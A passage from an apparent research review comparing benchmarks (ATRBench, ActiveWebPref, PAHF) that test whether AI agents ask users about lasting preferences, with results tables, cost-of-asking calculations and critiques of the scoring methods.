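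Suppose the agent has just booked a restaurant and asks, "For future invitations, should I turn down crowded or loud events?" The Router identifies this as a question about the future, and the Classifier finds the matching rule. The simulated user's reply thanks the agent for the booking and includes a placeholder, which the program replaces with a sentence about avoiding crowds and noise. That sentence stays in the record, so the agent can use it when the invitation arrives.

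In this design, the wording of a question strongly affects the answer. If the agent had asked whether the user wanted somewhere quiet *tonight*, the Router would have let the message through as an ordinary question about the current task. The simulated user is told to express no preference on anything outside the details of the current request, even when the agent offers two options. A user whose hidden rule is to avoid noise would then say that either is fine, and this misleading answer would go into the record. A real person would probably have mentioned the noise. ATRBench therefore gives no credit for asking about the case at hand and remembering the answer, which is a common way for assistants to learn about people.

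Wu and colleagues checked both models by hand on samples from the finished runs. The Router was right about whether a message asked for a standing preference in all 200 cases. The Classifier made more errors. Of 100 questions it had matched to a rule, 10 fitted no rule, so the agent received an answer that its question should not have produced. Of 100 it had left unmatched, 4 did fit a rule, so the agent was wrongly told that the user had no preference.

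The 4-in-100 error rate matters because the Classifier left 4,359 questions unmatched and matched only 479. At the sampled error rates, it missed about 174 real matches and found about 431, or 71% of the total. Wu and colleagues report 95.7%, which they calculated on a sample with equal numbers of matched and unmatched questions. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the share of questions that hit a rule from 9.9% to about 12.5%. The correction is rough because 4 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 10%. That range would put the corrected share between about 10% and 18%, so more than four in five questions missed even at the upper end.

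### The measures and the four conditions

The main score is *test accuracy*, the share of test sessions in which the agent takes the action that the rule requires. Four other measures help to explain a low score:

- *Questions per session* is the average number of questions about standing preferences in each learning session. Ordinary questions about the current task don't count.
- *Coverage* is the share of the user's hidden rules that the agent learned by asking.
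- *Precision* is the share of its questions about standing preferences that matched a hidden rule.
- *Application rate* is the share of learned rules that the agent then followed in the test. It leaves out the rules that no learning session touched on.

Wu and colleagues calculate each measure for every user and then average over the 20 users. They ran each model under four conditions, which differ only in what the agent reads:

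- In the *default* condition, the prompt describes the agent as a long-term assistant that serves the same user across many tasks, but it doesn't mention learning the user's preferences.
- In the *prompted* condition, the agent also reads a definition of a standing rule and permission to ask about one. The prompt adds that questions use up the user's patience and that a good one prevents later errors.
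- In the *forced* condition, the agent must ask exactly one question about a standing rule in each session, once the current task is largely done. Only the wording of the prompt enforces this.
- The *oracle* skips the learning sessions. Before each test, it receives the answer to the one rule on which that test depends.

The full experiment had 13,632 learning sessions and 9,088 test sessions and took about 36 hours. Running it and building the benchmark cost about $1,730 in model fees, after discounts for reused text.

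### What the eight models did

The table gives test accuracy in each condition, then the number of questions per session and the precision of the forced questions. Both Gemini models were preview versions.

| Model | Default | Prompted | Forced | Oracle | Questions, prompted | Questions, forced | Precision, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.4% |
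| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% | 0.14 | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% | 0.51 | 1.01 | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 8.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 8.6% |
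| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 10.4% |

By default, the agents got between 15.0% and 23.7% of the tests right, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% for the oracle, so the models can do most of the tasks once they know the preference. The default agents seem to have asked almost nothing about standing preferences in their 4,544 learning sessions. The Router flagged 4,838 such questions in the whole experiment, and the averages in the table imply that nearly all of them came from the prompted and forced runs.

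Prompting the models that they could ask questions changed little for most of them. Only the two Gemini models asked regularly. Claude Opus 4.7 asked about four questions over an average of 28 sessions, and the other five models asked fewer than two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved the most. Its accuracy rose by 11.9 points, which closed 15.5% of the gap between its default and oracle scores. On average, prompting closed 4.8% of this gap across the eight models.

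Forcing the agents to ask led to more questions, but few of them matched a hidden rule. Seven of the eight models complied and asked about one question per session, and only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched a rule. MiniMax M2.7 mostly ignored the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 asked the average user about 29 questions and learned 2.2 of that user's 14.2 rules. When it could choose when to ask, 22.4% of its questions matched a rule, but it asked so few that it learned only one rule per user. Forced asking closed an average of 7.8% of the gap.

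The agents usually made good use of the preferences they learned. In the forced condition, Claude Opus 4.7 learned 15.6% of the rules and followed 83.2% of the learned rules that the application rate counts. Applying that rate to all of its learned rules, and its default pass rate of 22.2% to the remaining tests, gives an accuracy of 31.7%, close to the actual 32.1%. So nearly all of its shortfall comes from preferences it never learned.

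Four models learned enough rules in the prompted condition for Wu and colleagues to compare application rates, and all four had lower rates when forced to ask, by 1.7 to 28.6 points. Wu and colleagues do not claim that forced asking caused the drop, and the samples are small. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop, but its 100% application rate in the prompted condition is based on about six learned rules across all 20 users.

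Wu and colleagues ran each model only once per condition in the main experiment, and later repeated all four conditions three times for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap between the default and oracle conditions never fell below 62.7 points, so it is not an accident of one run. But forced asking improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy by 2.8 points in the main experiment and by an average of 6.2 points in the repeats, so a difference of two or three points between conditions in the table means little.

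These scores may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI announced two successors to GPT-5.4 in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also covers Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. But a stronger model might not do much better, because part of the difficulty is guessing what the benchmark contains.

### Guessing the hidden list

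Asking whether the user likes window seats is sensible, but if the user's rules don't mention seats, the user expresses no strong preference and ATRBench counts the question as a miss. Precision therefore depends partly on how well the agent's idea of a useful question matches the list that GPT-5.4 wrote. An agent that picked at random from 140 equally sensible questions, 14 of which matched a rule, would have a precision of 10%, about the same as the forced agents.

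The list also leaves out many preferences that a real user might have. GPT-5.4 proposed 496 rules, and Wu and colleagues kept 340 after two checks. One check removed preferences that an assistant would follow anyway, and the other removed those that did not translate cleanly into a tool call. Because current models are cautious, the instructions for the first check exclude a preference for archiving files over deleting them but allow one for deleting promotional emails outright. This check guards against lucky guesses, but an agent that asks about a discarded preference will be told that the user doesn't mind, even though GPT-5.4 had judged that preference plausible for that user.

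Broad questions do badly too. A person asked "Is there anything I should know about how you like to travel?" might list three things. In ATRBench, the Router copies out one question per message and the Classifier matches it to at most one rule, so no message can uncover more than one preference. A question too general to have a direct answer may match no rule. The best strategy in the benchmark is therefore to ask narrow questions one at a time, which may not be best with people.

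Wang and colleagues avoid the guessing problem in ActiveWebPref by giving the agent the full list of attributes that a user might have preferences about and letting it choose which to ask about. This makes the choice of questions easier to score, but the agent no longer has to think up what to ask, as a real assistant would. ATRBench does test this, but has no reference for how well it can be done. The oracle can't serve as one, because it receives the right answer without having to find the question. A more informative reference would be an agent or a person who saw the same learning sessions and tried to ask the best possible 28 questions. If that questioner learned half of the rules, the models' 10% to 16% coverage would look poor. If it learned only a fifth, most of the gap would be out of reach for anyone.

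Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's expectations about which preferences matter affect how many questions it asks and its coverage. They argue that the accuracy gap does not depend on these expectations, because the oracle receives each answer directly. This is true of the gap's size, but they also describe the gap as a failure of proactivity, and that interpretation depends on how many of the rules an attentive assistant could have discovered.

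The prompts for the learning sessions also don't include the fact that the user will be away when the later tasks arrive, which would give agents more reason to ask early. An agent that expects the user to stay available can reasonably wait to ask about invitations until one comes, when it will know that the answer matters, but in ATRBench waiting always fails. The default score therefore reflects both a lack of foresight and a reasonable habit of waiting. Telling agents in the prompt that the user will be away could separate the two.

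### The missing penalty for questions

Wu and colleagues define the aim of Ask-to-Remember as expected net utility over future tasks, but test accuracy doesn't account for the burden of asking. Although they also report the number of questions, an agent loses no accuracy by asking more, and the simulated user isn't instructed to tire of questions.

The break-even calculation from the previous section accounts for the user's effort in answering questions, which accuracy alone leaves out. For Claude Opus 4.7, moving from the default to the prompted condition added about 4 questions per user and 0.92 correct tests, or 0.23 of a test per question. Moving from the prompted to the forced condition added about 25 more questions but only 0.48 of a test, or 0.02 per question. Forced asking has the highest accuracy of the three, but the prompted agent is better if the effort of answering a question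 outweighs a fiftieth of the benefit of a correctly handled task. The accuracy gain from prompted to forced asking is also small enough to be chance, given how much the scores varied in the repeated runs.

An agent trained only for accuracy would learn to ask constantly. Wu and colleagues warn that a system optimised for this kind of asking could become intrusive or keep personal information longer than the user expects, and they recommend that users control what it remembers. ActiveWebPref addresses the separate problem of how much to penalise each question.

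### The audit of 100 rules

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 rules by hand, together with their tests and the relevant learning sessions, without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checks. These are the problems he or she looked for:

| Problem | Cases in 100 |
|---|---|
| An agent that doesn't know the rule would pass the test anyway | 3 |
| The rule doesn't single out one right action | 8 |
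| The required action misstates the rule | 0 |
| A learning session states or strongly implies the preference | 0 |
| Choices consistent with the rule recur at least twice in the learning sessions | 19 |

Wu and colleagues argue that these flaws make the gap look smaller than it is. Ambiguous tests lower the oracle's score, and overly easy ones raise the default score. Repeated choices can also raise the default score, because an agent that notices the pattern doesn't need to ask. This argument holds for the size of the gap, but the 19 cases weaken the claim that an agent must ask to succeed. In those cases a good agent might infer the preference from the user's earlier choices, an ability that benchmarks that supply a user history, such as *iPrefBench* (2026), are designed to test.

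The audit covered the written specifications of the learning sessions, not the conversations that followed from them, so it would not have caught the misleading "no preference" replies to ordinary questions. It also did not test whether anyone could have guessed the rules from the sessions.

The scoring program has another weakness that the audit did not cover. Wu and colleagues want to score the agent's first relevant decision, because an absent user can't correct a mistake. But for the 59 rules about which tool to use, the program skips to the first turn in which the agent calls the right tool. As they describe it, an agent that sends a message without drafting it and then saves a draft would pass a test of whether it drafts before sending. This may partly explain why default agents passed 29.9% of these tests, compared with 17.1% of those about picking the right item and 18.3% of those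 about picking the right option.

### Synthetic users and a particular mix of tasks

Wu and colleagues name two main limits of their work. First, models generated the users, rules and tasks, so the 20 users are not a sample of any real population. They plan to base later versions on records of real people's sessions. Second, a fixed set of tests only approximates what a user might request later, and the scores depend on the mix of tests.

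On ATRBench, the gap between default agents and the oracle varies widely by subject. In shopping, default agents passed 8.0% of the tests and the oracle passed 89.4%, a gap of 81.4 points. For messages, they passed 48.2% and 91.1%, a gap of 42.9 points. An assistant that mostly handles email could therefore meet the tested preferences by guessing about half the time, while one that mostly shops would nearly always go against them.

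## When does a question repay its cost over later tasks?

ATRBench does not penalize agents for asking questions. ActiveWebPref, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures the value of an answer and the effort of giving it on one scale. The agent has to choose which missing preferences to ask about when it could finish the current task without them. Wang and colleagues call both this problem and their method for solving it *Active Preference Acquisition* (APA).

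APA does slightly better overall than an agent that considers only the current task when deciding whether to ask. Its advantage appears in longer task sequences, where small gains add up. The evidence for asking early is much weaker. An agent that can still reach the user later can usually wait for the first task that needs the answer.

### The value of a missing preference

Suppose an agent has reached task t in a sequence of T tasks and doesn't know some preference m. Wang and colleagues define the value of asking about it as

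(expected gain from knowing m, summed over tasks t + 1 to T) − λ × asking cost − β × disclosure risk

The gain on a task is the value of the agent's choice if it knows m, minus the value of its choice if it doesn't. The asking cost applies even if the user refuses to answer, but the disclosure risk, which depends on how sensitive the information is, applies only if the user answers. The weights λ and β, set to 0.5 and 0.25 in the main tests, convert the asking cost and the disclosure risk into task value.

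*Current-task valuation*, the rule that Dong and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, counts only the gain on the task at hand. An agent that follows it still gets many chances to ask, because it repeats the calculation at every new task. Wang and colleagues prove a simple proposition about when those chances are not enough:

- If the gain from knowing a preference is below the cost of asking on every task, current-task valuation never asks about it, however long the sequence.
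- If every relevant task brings the same gain g, asking is worthwhile once the expected number of relevant future tasks exceeds the cost divided by g.

The agent makes each comparison separately, so a hundred small gains count for no more than one. No single task justifies asking about the seat preference from the first section, but all of the later tasks together do. Wang and colleagues call such preferences *amortization-dependent*; this report uses the term *reuse-dependent*.

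Whether a preference is reuse-dependent can change as the agent learns other things. In one logged case, knowing a user's favourite cuisine was worth at most 0.070 on any single task, less than the 0.075 cost of asking. Learning how far the user would travel to a restaurant then ruled out some options and raised the value of knowing the cuisine to 0.095 on one dining task, so an agent using current-task valuation asked about it.

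Vats and colleagues made a similar calculation for a robot that packs objects from a conveyor and knows which tasks are coming. Before asking how the user wants an object handled, the robot plans the rest of the sequence once for each possible answer. It asks the question when the average cost of those plans, plus the cost of asking, is no higher than the cost of its best plan without asking. In simulation, the planner's total cost was 12% to 20% lower than that of the best rival method, although part of the reduction came from better decisions about when to request a lesson or hand a task to the human. The calculation is harder for a web agent because it has to guess what the user will want in the future.

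### How APA chooses its questions

The agent can ask before the first task and again whenever a task arrives. Each time, it goes through these steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, picks up to ten unknown preferences from a public list and words a question for each. Preferences that it picked earlier and has not yet asked about stay in the running.
2. The same model estimates how likely each type of task is to come up. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the number of tasks left.
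3. For each preference and each type of task, the agent tries out three sample tasks. It calculates how often the preference matters and how much knowing it would improve the choice on average.
4. It multiplies the expected number of tasks of each type by these two figures, adds up the results and subtracts the weighted asking cost and disclosure risk. The result is the preference's score.
5. Among the questions it can still afford, it asks the one with the highest score per unit of asking cost.
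6. It stores the answer, recalculates the remaining scores and repeats step 5 until no score is positive or it has used up its allowance.

The allowance is 0.5 of asking cost each time. Recalculating after every answer matters because answers can overlap. For example, a user who has already said they always fly business class may gain little from a question about legroom.

For example, suppose an agent expects three more flights. Knowing the user's seat preference would help on two of its three sample flights, by an average of 0.14, so the expected gain is 3 × 2/3 × 0.14 = 0.28. If the question has an asking cost of 0.2 and no disclosure risk, its score is 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18. A question about the user's meal budget has a score of 0.25 and an asking cost of 0.4. The agent asks about the seat because that question scores 0.90 per unit of asking cost, compared with 0.63 for the meal-budget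 question. The remaining allowance of 0.3 is less than the meal-budget question's asking cost, so that question has to wait for the next task.

In this example, the agent would have done better to ask about the budget first, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that step 5 finds the best set of questions. Such a mistake usually only delays a question, because the allowance renews with each task.

### The benchmark

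ActiveWebPref has 16 types of task in five areas: travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work events. Each user has a hidden profile of 27 attributes, three of them highly sensitive, and the agent is not initially given 53% of the 27. Of the 180 test users, half have profiles like those in the development data, and half have combinations of preferences that never occur there. The main test covers the first 10 of each user's 20 tasks.

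In each task, the agent picks from a set of made-up options, such as flights with different seats, layovers and prices. An option that breaks a firm limit, such as a maximum price, is worth 0. Any other option is worth 0.2 + 0.8s, where s is a score between 0 and 1. When the user has softer preferences relevant to the task, general quality makes up 30% of s, and those preferences share the other 70% equally. Suppose a flight has a quality of 0.8 and the user cares about the seat and the layover. If the flight satisfies both preferences, s is 0.24 + 0.70 = 0.94 and the booking is worth 0.952. If only the seat is wrong, s is 0.59 and the booking is worth 0.672. Knowing the seat preference would add 0.28 if the agent would otherwise have chosen the wrong seat, and nothing if it would have guessed right.

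The simulated user is a deterministic program that looks up the requested attribute and returns only its value. It refuses highly sensitive questions. These rules make the accounting exact, but a real user could easily misread a question that the program matches correctly by attribute label.

All agents use the same code to pick options. Wang and colleagues built two versions of the agent that uses current-task valuation. In one, Qwen3-8B estimates how likely each possible answer is, as in Dong and colleagues' method. In the other, the agent treats the listed possibilities as equally likely, which is also how APA handles unknown preferences. The second version did better, with a net utility of 6.664 against 6.480, and is the one in the main comparison.

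Poor probability estimates may explain the weaker result, and they also seem to have hurt the original method when the penalty per question was high. Dong and colleagues tested that method on a mix of animal guessing and medical diagnosis with a penalty of 0.20 per question, and the agent's average score was −0.96. Never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should do no worse on average than one that never asks.

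### Scoring the agents

Wang and colleagues report four main measures of whether an agent asked well:

- *Net utility* is the total value of the tasks minus 0.5 × total asking cost and 0.25 × total disclosure risk.
- *Oracle regret* is the oracle's net utility minus the agent's.
- The *unnecessary question rate* is the share of preferences the agent asked about that added no value to any task in the sequence.
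- The *missed valuable rate* is the share of a user's valuable missing preferences that the agent never learned. A preference counts as valuable if knowing it alone from the start would have raised the total task value by at least 0.2 more than the weighted cost of asking.

As before, the oracle has access to the hidden answers and the future tasks, but its questions still count against its budget. A program finds the oracle's question schedule by searching all the schedules that fit within that budget.

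| Policy | Questions | Task value | Asking cost | Disclosure risk | Net utility | Regret | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 | 0 | 0 | 6.289 | 0.769 | – |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 3.977 | 1.428 | 4.918 | 2.147 | 72.8% |
| Language model ranks the questions | 11.3 | 7.080 | 2.455 | 0.883 | 5.631 | 1.427 | 74.1% |
| Current-task valuation | 2.0 | 6.853 | 0.379 | 0 | 6.664 | 0.395 | 31.4% |
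| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 0.680 | 0.058 | 6.755 | 0.304 | 38.7% |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.265 | 0.400 | 0.028 | 7.058 | 0 | 2.9% |

These are averages per user over ten tasks. The net utility of APA, for example, is

7.109 − 0.5 × 0.680 − 0.25 × 0.058 = 7.109 − 0.340 − 0.0145 = 6.7545

which matches the reported 6.755. Its regret is 7.058 − 6.755 = 0.303, and the reported 0.304 differs only through rounding. The regret for asking everything is relative to an oracle with no allowance limit, whose net utility is 7.065.

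The unnecessary question rate is a harsh measure because it judges each question after the answer is known. If the agent asks whether the user wants an aisle seat, the user says yes, and the agent would have booked one anyway, the question counts as unnecessary, even though the agent could not have known the answer beforehand. No real agent can match the oracle's 2.9%, because the oracle sees the answers before deciding whether to ask.

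### A small overall advantage

APA beats current-task valuation by 0.091 over ten tasks (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.174). The p-value is 0.02 before correction and 0.06 after correcting for the 15 comparisons in the same group, so the evidence for an advantage across all users is suggestive at best. The difference is also small, since current-task valuation achieves 80% of APA's improvement over never asking.

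The case against asking everything is much clearer. Asking everything raises task value by 0.974 over never asking, but the weighted cost of its questions is more than twice that gain. APA gets 84% of the gain with 28% of the questions. Its net utility is 1.837 higher than that of asking everything, with an interval from 1.750 to 1.922.

Letting a language model decide what is important to know also did worse than never asking. The model learned every decoy attribute, such as a favourite colour, while APA learned none. Both the choice of questions and their number were a problem. When each user's total asking cost was capped at APA's, the language model's ranking scored 6.188 and random questions scored 6.234, both below the 6.289 for never asking. A policy that favoured the preferences likely to come up most often scored 6.400.

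One simple rule came close to APA. It ranks preferences by the largest difference they could make to any type of task and ignores how often that type comes up. With the capped budget, its net utility was 6.683, only 0.072 below APA (interval 0.031 to 0.114, corrected p = 0.0025). However, that cap already reflects APA's decision about how much to ask. Without the cap, and with an allowance of 1 per task, the rule ends up asking about everything it can, and its net utility falls to 4.904. Much of APA's benefit therefore seems to come from stopping at the right point.

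### How the ranking depends on the price

All of these scores depend on the weight that Wang and colleagues chose for the user's effort. The break-even price shows how far the weight could move before current-task valuation overtook APA. APA's questions add 7.109 − 6.853 = 0.256 in task value and 0.0145 in weighted disclosure risk. They also add 0.680 − 0.379 = 0.301 in asking cost. The two policies are equal when the weight on asking cost is

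(0.256 − 0.0145) / 0.301 = 0.80

compared with the 0.5 used in the benchmark. The next table gives the net utility for several weights, assuming that each agent asks the same questions as before and that the weight on disclosure risk stays at 0.25.

| Weight on asking cost | Never ask | Current-task valuation | APA | Ask everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.289 | 6.853 | 7.095 | 6.906 |
| 0.5 | 6.289 | 6.664 | 6.755 | 4.918 |
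| 0.8 | 6.289 | 6.550 | 6.551 | 3.724 |
| 1.2 | 6.289 | 6.398 | 6.279 | 2.134 |

Asking everything scores lower than APA even when the user's effort has zero weight, because the extra answers add more disclosure risk than task value. At a weight of 1.2, APA scores just below never asking.

The break-even weight could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 1.08, based on the ends of the confidence interval for the difference in net utility and treating the difference in asking cost as exact. The low end is barely above the weight used in the benchmark. The calculation also assumes that agents ask the same questions at every weight. An agent told of a higher weight would ask fewer, so APA could remain ahead at weights above 0.8.

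APA asks 1.67 more questions than current-task valuation, and each extra question adds an average of 0.153 in task value. If a perfectly completed task is worth ten minutes of the user's time, as in the earlier example, each extra question adds about 90 seconds of value. The benchmark deducts the equivalent of about 60 seconds per question, including the disclosure risk. Nobody measured how much of a burden answering such questions is for real users.

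### Preferences that pay only through reuse

The overall average mixes two kinds of preference. Some are worth asking about for a single task, and both agents nearly always ask about those. Others are worth asking about only if the answer is reused in later tasks. The difference between the agents should come from this second kind, so Wang and colleagues counted those preferences. For each preference that was missing at the start, that the user would reveal and that the agent could ask about within its budget, they added up the expected gains over the user's actual tasks.

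Over 20 tasks, 576 of these missing preferences were worth more than their cost, and 198 of those (34.4%) were reuse-dependent. Over 10 tasks, the share was 21.2% because there were fewer chances for reuse. Current-task valuation learned 10 of the 198 (5.1%), and APA learned 159 (80.3%). In all 10, as with the cuisine preference, an earlier answer had raised the value of the next one.

The gap between 5.1% and 80.3% is much larger than the gap in net utility. By definition, a reuse-dependent preference adds less to any single task than asking about it subtracts, so missing one usually lowers net utility only a little. Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, APA's advantage over 20 tasks was 0.263 (interval 0.071 to 0.479, corrected p = 0.02). Among the 71 such users in the ten-task test, it was 0.148 (corrected p = 0.07).

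For users with at least one reuse-dependent preference, the missed valuable rate over 20 tasks was 46% for current-task valuation, 15% for APA and 17% for the oracle. The oracle can have a higher rate than APA despite having the highest net utility because the measure values each preference alone. When knowing either of two preferences would be enough, the measure can count both as valuable, and an agent that asks about only one is then counted as missing the other. The measure also includes preferences that no agent can ask about within the allowance.

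Across all 180 users, APA's net utility was 0.004 to 0.021 lower than that of current-task valuation in sequences of one, three or five tasks, but 0.091 higher at ten tasks and 0.175 higher at twenty. The advantage at twenty tasks is not statistically significant after correction for 15 such tests, but the 0.186 increase in APA's relative net utility from one task to twenty is significant (interval 0.057 to 0.339, corrected p = 0.03).

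To see the effect more clearly, Wang and colleagues generated 16,560 more users and kept the 60 with the most reuse-dependent preferences. With these users, APA was ahead by 0.354 after ten tasks and by 1.296 after twenty, and current-task valuation learned none of the reuse-dependent preferences. These results confirm that the mechanism works as the proposition predicts, but they don't show how common such users are, since 40 of the 60 mainly had dining tasks. The simple rule that ignores how often a task comes up was only 0.114 behind APA after ten tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

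### The oracle asks less and can wait

The oracle asked 2.1 questions per user, about as many as current-task valuation and fewer than APA's 3.7. Over 20 tasks it learned 44.9% of the reuse-dependent preferences, compared with APA's 80.3%, but its total gain from them was larger. The average gain per preference learned was about 0.50 for the oracle and 0.23 for APA. Agents should therefore not aim to learn as many reuse-dependent preferences as possible.

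Part of this difference comes from information that no real agent has, which lets the oracle skip a question if the answer would only confirm the agent's default choice. But part of it may come from APA's poor estimates of how valuable each preference would be. These estimates correlated only weakly with the actual gains, with a rank correlation of 0.215 in the main test, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

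The oracle never asked about a reuse-dependent preference before the first task that used it, whereas APA did so for 92 of the 198. The oracle chooses the later of two equally good schedules, so this result shows that waiting lost nothing but doesn't show that asking earlier would have been worse. Unlike current-task valuation, the oracle counts later reuse when it decides whether to ask, but it doesn't need to ask sooner.

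A real agent has another reason to wait, because it doesn't know whether the relevant task will ever come. The best policy in this benchmark may be to wait until a flight booking arrives and then value the seat question by its benefit to that flight and all later ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this policy by itself. In their main comparison, APA could also ask before the first task, but the agent that valued questions only for the current task could not. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of counting reuse from the effect of asking early.

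Early questions did help the oracle in two cases among the 180 users over ten tasks, where the allowance was too small to ask everything in the task that needed it. In one case, a task needed both the distance the user would travel to a restaurant and their meal budget. Asking about both would have cost 0.6, over the limit of 0.5, so the oracle asked about the distance one task earlier. Neither case involved a reuse-dependent preference.

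### A uniform forecast works as well

APA uses a language model to predict which types of task the user will bring next. Replacing this prediction with equal probabilities for all 16 types changed net utility from 6.755 to 6.760, a difference well within chance. Considering only the actual next task, which a real agent could not know in advance, reduced net utility to 6.683, a drop that was also not significant after correction.

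Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tasks in ActiveWebPref may be so evenly spread that equal probabilities are already a good forecast, or Qwen3-8B may be too weak to improve on it. A user who flies every week and never eats out would test forecasting better, and a current frontier model might forecast better than Qwen3-8B.

Both versions of the agent also know exactly how many tasks remain, which a real assistant does not. The expected gain from a question grows with that number, so if the agent expects 20 more tasks and the user leaves after five, many of its questions will not have been worth asking. The comparison shows that the agent did not need to predict the *mix* of future tasks on this benchmark, but it does not show how well the agent would do if it also had to predict their number.

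### When the user will be away

In ActiveWebPref, the user can answer a question at every task, and the cost of asking never changes. An agent with a large enough allowance therefore loses nothing by waiting to ask. Waiting becomes a risk if the agent may be unable to reach the user when the answer matters.

Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, there is a 50% chance that a later task will need the answer, and the answer would add 0.60 to the score on that task. Asking now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.15. An agent that waits incurs the penalty only if the task arrives. If it is certain to reach the user then, waiting is better, with an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.225. If it has no chance of reaching the user later, waiting gains nothing and the agent should ask now. With these numbers, asking now and waiting have the same expected gain when the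 chance of reaching the user later is two in three.

In ATRBench, the user is always offline when a preference matters, whereas in ActiveWebPref the user can always be asked. An agent that waits for the relevant task before asking could therefore do well on ActiveWebPref and fail completely on ATRBench. A travel agent that rebooks cancelled flights while its user is asleep is closer to ATRBench, and one that helps with purchases during a conversation is closer to ActiveWebPref.

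Sometimes the agent can also act first and let the user correct it. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option when it compares asking with acting. It simulates the user's likely reaction to its best guess and adds the value of a corrected second attempt to the value of acting now. When corrections were easy, the assistant often estimated that a question would add nothing. The paper's tests cover single conversations, but the same reasoning applies to lasting preferences, since an agent can store a correction just as it stores an answer. Acting first requires that the user notice the mistake and can reverse it, which is easier with a draft email than with a non-refundable ticket.

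An agent that postpones a question until a task needs the answer should still ask it before starting that task, even when the user is always available. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer falls as an agent works through one long task. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had completed 10% of the work, because by then the agent had built on a wrong assumption. Asking about missing inputs remained worthwhile until roughly the halfway point. After that, asking for any kind of missing information led to worse results than never asking.

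## What happens to asking when the user's preferences change?

A stored answer is useful only while it stays true. Suppose a user tells her agent in March that she likes window seats, but after a knee operation in June she needs the aisle. The agent still has a clear note about window seats, so it doesn't ask and books the wrong seat on every flight after that. A change in a user's preferences during a sequence of tasks is called *preference drift*. ATRBench and ActiveWebPref keep each user's preferences fixed, so neither can detect this failure.

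*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues at Meta, Princeton and Duke, February 2026) directly tests what happens when a user's preferences change. In its method, PAHF, the agent can ask before it acts, the user can correct it afterwards, and both kinds of feedback update the agent's memory. In household tasks, an agent that could ask but never received corrections ended up performing worse after the change than an agent with no memory. The shopping results are less clear.

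### How the agent asks, acts and learns

Each task goes through these steps:

1. The agent searches its notes about the user for the few that are most similar to the current request and scene.
2. If it still can't tell what the user wants, it may ask one question.
3. It chooses one of the available options.
4. If the choice is wrong, the user corrects it.
5. A language model checks whether the answer or correction contains anything personal and condenses it into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model rewrites that note. Otherwise the agent adds a new one.

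Liang and colleagues compare this agent with three others. One has no memory, one can ask questions but gets no corrections, and one gets corrections but can't ask. In the main experiments, GPT-4o is both the agent and the simulated user.

### The two simulated users

In the household tasks, a robot chooses among four actions, for example when deciding which drink to fetch or which shelf to use. Each of the 40 users has a profile with nine categories of preference and many exceptions. One user, Alex, usually wants black coffee but prefers herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. A language model with the user's profile in its prompt answers the robot's questions and comments on what the robot did.

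In the shopping tasks, the agent buys one of three products or nothing. There are ten kinds of product with three features each, and each of the 20 users has preferred, acceptable and disliked values for every feature. A product is right only if all three of its features are preferred or acceptable. Many wrong products have only one disliked feature.

The simulated shopper has two parts. Before the purchase, a language model answers the agent's questions, covering only the feature asked about. A fixed program then checks the purchase and, if it is wrong, identifies the feature at fault. This makes the corrections exact, although the answers can still vary.

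### Learn, test, change, test again

The experiment has four phases, with 30 household scenarios or 45 shopping scenarios per user in each:

1. *Learning.* The agent starts with an empty memory and works through the scenarios several times, with whatever feedback its design allows.
2. *First test.* The same users bring new requests. The agent gets no feedback and has to rely on its notes.
3. *Change.* Each user gets a new profile, and the agent works through the scenarios from phase 1 again. Nobody tells it in advance that anything has changed.
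4. *Second test.* The agent handles new requests under the new profile, again without feedback.

Phase 3 uses the same requests and options as phase 1, and only the correct answers change. So if the score is lower in phase 3, harder requests can't be the reason.

The simulated users' preferences change drastically. Household users reverse the beliefs behind their preferences, so Alex now wants an energy drink when drowsy, and a user who stored things on high shelves for hygiene now wants low shelves for easy access. For shoppers, the researchers redraw all feature preferences at random.

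### What the three measures count

*Success rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. *Feedback frequency* is the share of tasks in which the user answered a question or corrected the agent. *Average cumulative personalization error* is the average error rate from the start of a learning phase up to a given pass through the scenarios. If an agent gets 60% of the tasks wrong on the first pass, 40% on the second and 20% on the third, this average is 60%, then 50%, then 40%. Multiplying the average by the number of tasks so far gives cumulative regret against an oracle that always knows the user's current preferences and makes no mistakes.

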